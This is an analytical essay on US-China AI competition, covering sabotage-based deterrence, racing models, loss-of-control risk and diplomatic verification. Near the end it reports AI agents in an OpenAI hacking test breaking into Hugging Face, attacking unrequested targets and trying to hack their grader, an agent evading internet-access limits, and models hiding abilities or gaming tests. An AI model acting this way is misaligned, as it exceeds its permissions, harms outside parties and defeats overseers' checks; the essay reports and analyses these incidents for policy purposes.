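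Rendall and colleagues think that most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and that neither power would readily go to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

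China may also have its own reasons to hold off on sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would damage the projects China was learning from. Mueller also thinks Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. But a preventive attack could appeal to the country in the lead, to keep rivals from catching up.

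### When the threat deters

Sabotage can be worthwhile for the attacker without deterring the victim. Suppose American leaders expect their project to bring dominance and value that at 100. If sabotage succeeds, they lose the project and a further 20 in damage. They also rate a major war at a loss of 150. If they race and China responds with the cyberattack from the table, they can expect

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 − 0.05 × 150 = 44.5

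If stopping the project is worth nothing to them, they will race anyway. With the missile strike the result is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 − 0.25 × 150 = −33.5

and they would do better to stop. The trouble is that China would not want to carry out the missile strike unless it thought domination more likely than not. In this example the threat that China would carry out is too weak to deter, and the threat that could deter is hard to believe.

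*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, raises a similar objection. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has destroyed, so a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If each side reserved its worst threats for the riskiest methods, the other might choose safer ones. A rival that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but most come from slowing the race or learning about it, and they fall short of the restraint that nuclear deterrence has produced.

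Restraint is much easier to achieve if it brings a reward. In the example, American leaders who fear only the cyberattack would still stop if a settlement was worth more than 44.5 to them. The settlement might include trade, access to each other's research or just the assurance that China had stopped too. Fear of losing control of AI also makes restraint easier to achieve, because it makes the prize worth less.

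Several recent mathematical models examine this choice. A RAND report compares the benefit a state expects from moving first with the risks it perceives in accelerating towards AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses a series of games and finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models can show that restraint is consistent with self-interest, but the result depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is.

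A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM is not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own. Whether it is one depends on what each country can see. If both must choose without seeing what the other is doing, mutual restraint is unstable, because a country that expects no sabotage would rather race. But if China can see an American race begin, it may still have time to respond with an attack that it is willing to make and the United States wants to avoid. In that case, American leaders who understand this will not start a race, and neither side gains by changing course. The objection therefore holds for secret or very fast projects, but not for all projects.

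### Hidden and dispersed projects

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither government can watch the other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can count data centres, and customs records can help count chips, but neither reveals better algorithms. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because it needed far less computing power than they expected. Work may also be spread over a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites.

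Each government would also have a reason to mislead the other, since a country that feared sabotage would pretend to be further behind than it was. The spying that MAIM requires would look much like the spying a country would do to steal a model and win.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a great deal of heat. Such buildings are hard to hide or put underground. They add that security at most laboratories is so poor that a capable intelligence service can find out what is happening inside. This is a persuasive case that a rival could detect large projects, at least while frontier training needs so many chips, but a less convincing one that it could tell what they are for. The same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to designing a new model.

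Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 100 large projects, five of which are bids for dominance. It recognises 90 percent of those five, but wrongly raises the alarm about 10 percent of the other 95. It will raise about 14 alarms, more than nine of them false. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and American analysts mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Washington sabotages the project, and Beijing retaliates for an attack it did nothing to provoke.

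The two countries would not be equally able to monitor each other's AI projects. Arnold thinks that China has the easier task, because American laboratories are less secure and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens for foreign spies. Chinese companies help the Americans by publishing many of their models, but these companies can keep their most worrying work private. If only China can see its rival's projects, only the United States has to fear a well-aimed attack.

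### A fast intelligence explosion

MAIM needs time for spies to report, leaders to decide and saboteurs to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that there may not be enough time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks superintelligence could follow within days or weeks once AI does all the research on better AI. They answer that most projections put that interval at months to years, and that if it turned out to be shorter, states could agree on an earlier limit and enforce it with inspections.

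Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there is little evidence for either estimate. Suppose AI capability doubled every month and a government took six weeks to decide how to respond to a report. By then the rival's system would be almost three times as capable as the report described. It might also have become good at finding the malware that the saboteurs planned to use.

A slow intelligence explosion leaves more time for sabotage, but it also gives the leader less of an advantage, so its rival has less reason to risk sabotage. MAIM is therefore most useful at intermediate speeds, when an explosion is fast enough to bring dominance and slow enough to interrupt. No one can say in advance how wide that range is.

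Fear of a fast intelligence explosion could also lead a country to attack sooner. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike as soon as it believes its rival is close, and so decides to strike earlier itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies mainly in a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, since a fast race that both sides kept secret would have both dangers.

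### Where to draw the line

An incoming nuclear missile is a clear reason to respond, but progress in AI comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". In the earlier example, the cyberattack becomes worthwhile once the chance of domination passes 21 percent. If each new American model adds two percentage points to that chance, it takes eleven models to justify an attack, and a government that considers each release separately might never act.

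Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. This is much better than a line at "AGI", which nobody could apply. But AI will probably take over research gradually. A laboratory in which AI does 95 percent of the work may be almost as dangerous as one in which it does everything, and a company could stay on the permitted side of the line by employing a few people to approve the AI systems' decisions.

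They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise line. The United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested this threat by shutting down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. In his chapter, Mueller gives a reason to agree, which is that an opponent that knows the exact line also knows how far it can safely go.

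A vague red line works better for blackouts than for AI research. Everyone notices a blackout, and no company causes one as part of its normal business, so a government can avoid causing one without knowing exactly where the line is. American laboratories, however, are already trying to automate their research for commercial reasons. If China never said how much automation was too much, they could cross its line by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest regular talks to make the limits clearer over time, and say that early, mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

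Sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim knows that there was an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not depend on the victim also knowing who was responsible. But the sabotage that is hardest to detect, and so safest for the attacker, is the least useful as a warning. If a hacker quietly spoils a training run, the developers may blame a fault in their own software and start again.

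### Recovery

Sabotage also has to cause enough delay to matter. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Destroying the data centre would not destroy the model if the company had kept a copy elsewhere, which is easy to do because the weights of the largest models fit on a few hard drives. A company can also save its progress during training and resume from the last good version.

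Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known sabotage of this kind. In 2009 and 2010 it destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them within about a year, later installed many more, and learned to expect such attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. This is the best answer to the objection, because a country can't quickly replace the few factories and machines that make the best chips. But many of those factories and machines are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries outside the race. Blocking exports from Taiwan would probably start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, and would also hurt everyone else who buys chips there.

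A short delay could still help a country that is close behind. If the United States led by six months, sabotage that delayed American laboratories by six months would let China catch up, as long as China's own work continued. But if each attack delayed a project by only three months, stopping it for years would take four successful attacks a year. Each attack would also reveal a weakness that the defenders could repair.

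Stealing a rival's AI model might be more effective than destroying it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model's weights could count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft also does less visible damage and is less likely to provoke a war. But it leaves both countries with a dangerous system, so it would prevent one from dominating the other without preventing them from losing control of the AI.

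### Escalation to war

Wildeford and Delaney worry most that the threat of a nuclear response would deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that vague threats work. But if the policy has protected the power grid, it might also protect American data centres, which must remain open to attack for MAIM to work.

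Threatening to retaliate only against AI projects would not solve the problem. Mueller and his colleagues compare a country that is losing the race to a chess player who might gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If the United States has ten times as much valuable AI infrastructure as China, trading data centre for data centre favours China. To deter China, the United States would have to threaten something outside AI, which raises the risk of a larger war.

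The higher rungs of the ladder may become more important over time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but they warn that AI may improve surveillance and computer security until covert sabotage no longer works. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the table, the cyberattack's chance of success would fall, leaving China to choose between the missile strike and doing nothing.

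Some analysts take missile strikes seriously. Jacob Stokes of CNAS thinks the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI first, and should work out beforehand which ones to hit and with what weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that data centres have become military targets, but it is weak evidence that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime, because it happened during a war that had other causes and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

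Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, so sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials realise what superintelligence could do. They also warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stopping or copying the leaders.

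They are right that the motive to attack would exist without their proposal. But MAIM would also have governments choose to keep their data centres exposed and announce the conditions under which they would attack the other side's. Those choices could make an attack more likely if the planned talks and inspections never happen. Hendrycks and Khoja say that only the more stable forms of MAIM include inspections and enforcement. The version that two distrustful governments could start immediately would consist mostly of spying and malware.

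### Making an attack less attractive

A country that fears sabotage can try to change each part of the inequality. Mueller's chapter groups the possible measures into three strategies, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

Protection, such as stronger computer security, spare capacity, copies in several places and concealment, lowers an attack's chance of success. The defender pays most of the cost at the start, and an attacker can look for the one weak point the defender missed. Protection also deters poorly if attacking is almost free. An attack with a 5 percent chance of preventing an expected loss of 30 is worth 1.5, so a government would still try it if the cost and the risk of escalation together came to less than 1.5.

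Threats of retaliation make escalation riskier. Mueller thinks they are likely to deter large attacks, since crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few small strikes. They are much weaker against sabotage that the attacker expects to keep secret. He therefore recommends investing in the ability to trace attacks, which makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack.

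Reassurance reduces the loss the rival expects from falling behind. One simple measure is for the leading country to stop claiming that AGI will bring it overwhelming power. Mueller admits that the US government has little control over such claims, because AI companies use them to attract investors. He also thinks years of racing would make American assurances hard to believe, although a pause would not change China's opinion quickly either.

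The strategies can conflict, because a country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. MAIM would leave them exposed. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would continue its AI work but make the industry better able to survive attacks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes restraint on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

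Resilience seems the safer choice for the United States if progress remains steady, since it discourages attacks without requiring Washington to trust China's judgement about when to launch one. But it does less to solve the commitment problem, because a well-protected American project that was clearly heading for dominance would frighten China more than a vulnerable one. China might then attack before the protection was complete.

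Rewards could help, but they have the same weakness as promises. Mueller says they work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. For example, the United States could give Chinese companies access to its best models for as long as China refrained from sabotage. But the United States could withdraw that access if it later gained dominance, and Chinese leaders would know this when they accepted the offer. Giving China the models' weights would be more convincing, because China could keep using them whatever Washington decided later, but it would also give away much of the American lead.

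## Does racing make sense if the winner may lose control?

Racing to build superintelligence makes sense for a country that expects its rival to build it anyway and to be no more careful without competition. If the rival would be more careful without a close competitor, racing can be the worse choice, even for a country that would probably win. The choice also depends on how likely the winner is to lose control, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

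### A lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly to allow for caution. He thinks the leader might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it still controlled its systems, and might also have to move much of its compute from making them more capable to making them safer. A country two years ahead could do this and stay in front. He thinks a country only two months ahead would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly press on for fear of what its rival might do.

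He also thinks that only a clear leader could get other countries to accept safety rules. He cites nuclear energy as a precedent. The United States offered to help countries use it peacefully if they agreed not to build weapons, and it backed the arrangement with its military power.

Safety work takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind has little time to spare. But a lead improves safety only if the leader devotes the extra time to that work, and a six-month delay could use up most or all of the current American lead.

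### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

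The first danger is a preventive attack on the American project. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the United States could race without seriously risking such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might be secret, but its data centres, power use and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time for safety.

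This directly challenges Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to be safe might also be long enough to make China desperate. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Still, fear of escalation might hold China back, or its leaders might recognise the danger only late. The United States could then have some months to proceed cautiously.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the country that built it, though they don't estimate how likely loss of control is. Bauschard likewise questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

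Rapid progress in AI makes a loss of control more likely, whereas greater power alone only makes the consequences worse. If AI improves fast enough to make a short lead decisive, the methods that controlled earlier systems might stop working before anyone has developed new ones. A race adds to this risk by drawing people and compute away from safety research.

The third danger is dictatorship at home, which could arise even if the superintelligence obeys its owners. Katzke and Futerman compare the problem with an army's need for soldiers who refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would similarly need principles that override its operators' commands, and the public would have no say in choosing those principles if the project were hurried and secret.

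None of this proves that standing aside is safer. In one of their own examples, American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. They see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. Someone who thought extinction far worse than foreign rule might not. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when he considered the remote possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the risk.

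### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how competition affects safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

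A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is small, skill matters little and a team can easily win by taking risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and its safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. With that much safety, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. The formula supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe. It also shows another way to get the same result, which is to halve the enmity.

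The surprising result concerns information. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Cutting corners on safety then only slightly raises a team's chance of winning, and it makes the team's AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader that knows a rival is right behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. But more information isn't always worse. In the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing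 only their own.

Real laboratories are closer to the last column than to complete ignorance, since they publish test scores and newspapers report changes in the gap. On this model, a headline that China is only 3 percent behind could make the race more dangerous. The model does not cover proof that a rival has slowed down, which would give the leader less reason to hurry, so the result is only a weak argument against inspections.

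The model is also limited because the teams make only one choice and can't sabotage each other, reach an agreement or change their minds as they learn more. They know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, but a team that underestimated the danger would choose too little safety even with a comfortable lead.

### When racing beats standing aside

Suppose American leaders value victory at 100, defeat at −80 and loss of control at −1,000, whichever country causes it. They have a 60 percent chance of winning a race. If both countries race, the winner keeps control with probability 0.7. The expected value of racing is then

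0.7 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80) − 0.3 × 1,000 ≈ −280

If the United States stands aside, China wins for certain and keeps control with probability *q*, which gives

−80 × *q* − 1,000 × (1 − *q*)

If China is safer without a competitor and *q* is 0.8, this comes to −264, and standing aside is slightly better. If *q* stays at 0.7, it comes to −356, and racing is clearly better. The two choices are equal when *q* is about 0.78, so the decision depends on whether less pressure would make the remaining developer even eight percentage points safer.

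A Chinese project with no rival could take months to test each system. But its leaders might not think the extra tests necessary, or might hurry in case the Americans started again. Someone who shares Drexel's low opinion of Chinese safety practice will expect the project to be little safer without a rival.

The answer also depends on the overall risk. With these payoffs, racing is better if the winner would have more than about a 90 percent chance of keeping control, even if China working alone would be perfectly safe. The choice therefore becomes close at a risk of about 10 percent. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

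Racing and standing aside are not the only options, however. If neither country builds superintelligence and this counts as zero, racing is worse than mutual restraint unless the winner would keep control more than 97 percent of the time. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two numbers the other way round, but their text makes the meaning clear.)

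With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing whatever the other does.

A trust dilemma requires both governments to fear the technology. If Chinese leaders thought it was easy to control, they would gladly race alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for this. One of the four outcomes in its model, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, this outcome ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off the follower's chips does not end it.

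The United States could also slow down without stopping. If, in the example, extra caution cuts its chance of winning from 60 to 50 percent but raises the chance that the winner keeps control from 70 to 80 percent, the expected value improves from −280 to −192. Raising the chance of control by one percentage point is worth about as much as raising the chance of winning by eight, because losing control is so much worse in the example than losing to China.

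### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

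Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But OpenAI reported that it discovered its agents' likely role only on 20 July, a week after the attack. One of the leading companies had failed both to confine its agents and to notice quickly that they had escaped. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These cases are good evidence that developers' controls on today's systems are unreliable. We can't infer from them how often a superintelligence would escape, since both the systems and the safeguards would be different.

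Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable AI swarm, whose goals were just as far from what its developers intended, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks in August and says it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. In late September it announced another pause, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic then delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report. The company has moved dozens of specialists to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others.

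So companies will sometimes give up part of a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, although Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale work and expects to recover some of the time. Both companies acted only after serious warnings, and their delays were far shorter than the six months Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people at American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

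The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress take a similar position. They recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, and warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits.

### Slower, but still ahead

Amodei goes further than the letter and wants companies to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying dangerous behaviour in those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can study it. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

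His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek wider coordination with authoritarian ones. He is not calling for a complete halt to training.

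Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would deny China advanced chips and act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. The New Indian Express says the essay does not resolve the tension between slowing down and widening the lead.

The two aims are easier to reconcile if China depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow. If so, the United States could delay a dangerous new capability by about a year without China reaching it first. That is only the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

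How the United States slowed down would matter too. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead built models at the usual speed and released them later, China would have fewer new models to copy, and the lead might grow. Late release would make customers safer, but the most capable systems would keep improving just as fast inside the laboratories. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

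Competition among American companies is another obstacle. The leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Profile. If the United States led China by six months and one company used that time for safety work, its American rivals could overtake it long before China caught up. This is why Amodei wants the companies to coordinate. He admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

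Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to propose a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. Limits that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. The six-week delay is some evidence that he is sincere, since it gives Anthropic's competitors extra time.

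Another objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing so hard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's good safety practices lead others to adopt them. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and that the strategy works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. If so, rivals would copy its speed along with its inadequate precautions.

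Beijing objected to the restrictions and called Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026). In terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, chip controls may increase the leader's margin, Δ, but also increase enmity, *e*. If both rose by the same proportion, the leader would be no safer than before.

### The White House's objection

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump regards AI leadership as central to the competition with China and wants minimal regulation to preserve it. On 14 September he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). He also called fear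 of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

His strongest argument is about China. American rules would not bind Chinese laboratories, so an American slowdown could give up part of the lead and still leave the world exposed to a dangerous Chinese system. If the risk of losing control is only a few percent, the payoff example supports his view that the United States should not stand aside. But it doesn't show that full speed is better than a modest slowdown, which could be worth losing some of the lead.

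His point about existing powers is weaker. Prosecutors can punish a company after an accident, and the threat of this gives other companies a reason to be careful. But no penalty would help after an irreversible loss of control, and a company that expected its rivals to take the same risk might take it anyway.

The administration has accepted some outside checks. According to Amodei's second essay, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement in late September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law that includes limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself.

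One proposal he finds promising is a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a new frontier model to develop the next generation. If each period delayed American progress by its full length while Chinese laboratories kept their pace, two 90-day periods or three 60-day periods would erase a six-month lead.

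## Can the two countries agree on limits and check that they are kept?

The United States would lose much less of its lead in a cooling-off period if Chinese laboratories observed one too. But neither government is likely to hold back its best laboratories in return for a promise, so serious limits need verification, the technical and legal means of checking that a party keeps an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work, but the most precise of them need equipment that engineers have yet to build or test. By late November 2026 the two governments had made legally non-binding promises to hold talks, to warn each other of AI incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

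### The talks so far

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled meeting as a reason for each government to send technical experts along with senior officials. A Chinese statement in August 2024 suggested that a second round would follow, according to *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (Geopolitechs, 2024). But the Trump administration held no AI talks with China until September 2026.

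In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections, and it covered only that decision. It would not prevent either country from using AI to choose targets or to warn a president of incoming missiles.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments described the results differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The absence of AI from the fact sheet is weak evidence that the governments disagreed, since the White House wrote the document mainly to show American workers and farmers what they would gain.

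The two accounts of the Washington summit in September are much closer. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This item is one of eight outcomes in the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American version of the item, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "SI" instead of "AI".

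Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but a treaty restricting "super intelligence" would require them to agree whether the term meant any AI software or only systems far beyond human ability.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

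Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Its report does not mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

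Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. The first would cover a drone that chooses which truck to hit, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who weighs each decision or one who approves a new target every two seconds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so no text could settle what it means.

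Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but in the same remarks he repeated his line that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

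### Warnings, tests and weapons

The incident channel is the least ambitious agreement the two countries might reach. It would help most when an AI agent did damage that looked like an attack. Suppose agents escaped from an American laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital. A quick explanation from the American government could stop China from retaliating for something no American official had ordered. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

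The September texts do not settle the details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, and would probably need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

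A government could cheat by keeping quiet, or by calling a deliberate attack an accident. It might also give no warning because it didn't know what had happened, just as OpenAI didn't know for a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. A channel also only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* warns that China might demand concessions for taking part. It suggests this is less likely if both governments feel roughly equally at risk, because neither would then think it was doing the other a favour.

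Sharing methods for testing models would be a little more ambitious. If Chinese researchers found a way to detect that a model was hiding its abilities, American laboratories could use the method too, and both countries would be safer. Some tests are risky to share, because a good test of whether a model can help design a virus also shows what such a design requires. A government could cheat by presenting results from a weaker version of its model, or a company could train its model to pass tests the company had seen in advance. The other country would lose little from such cheating, because neither country gives up any capability under this kind of agreement.

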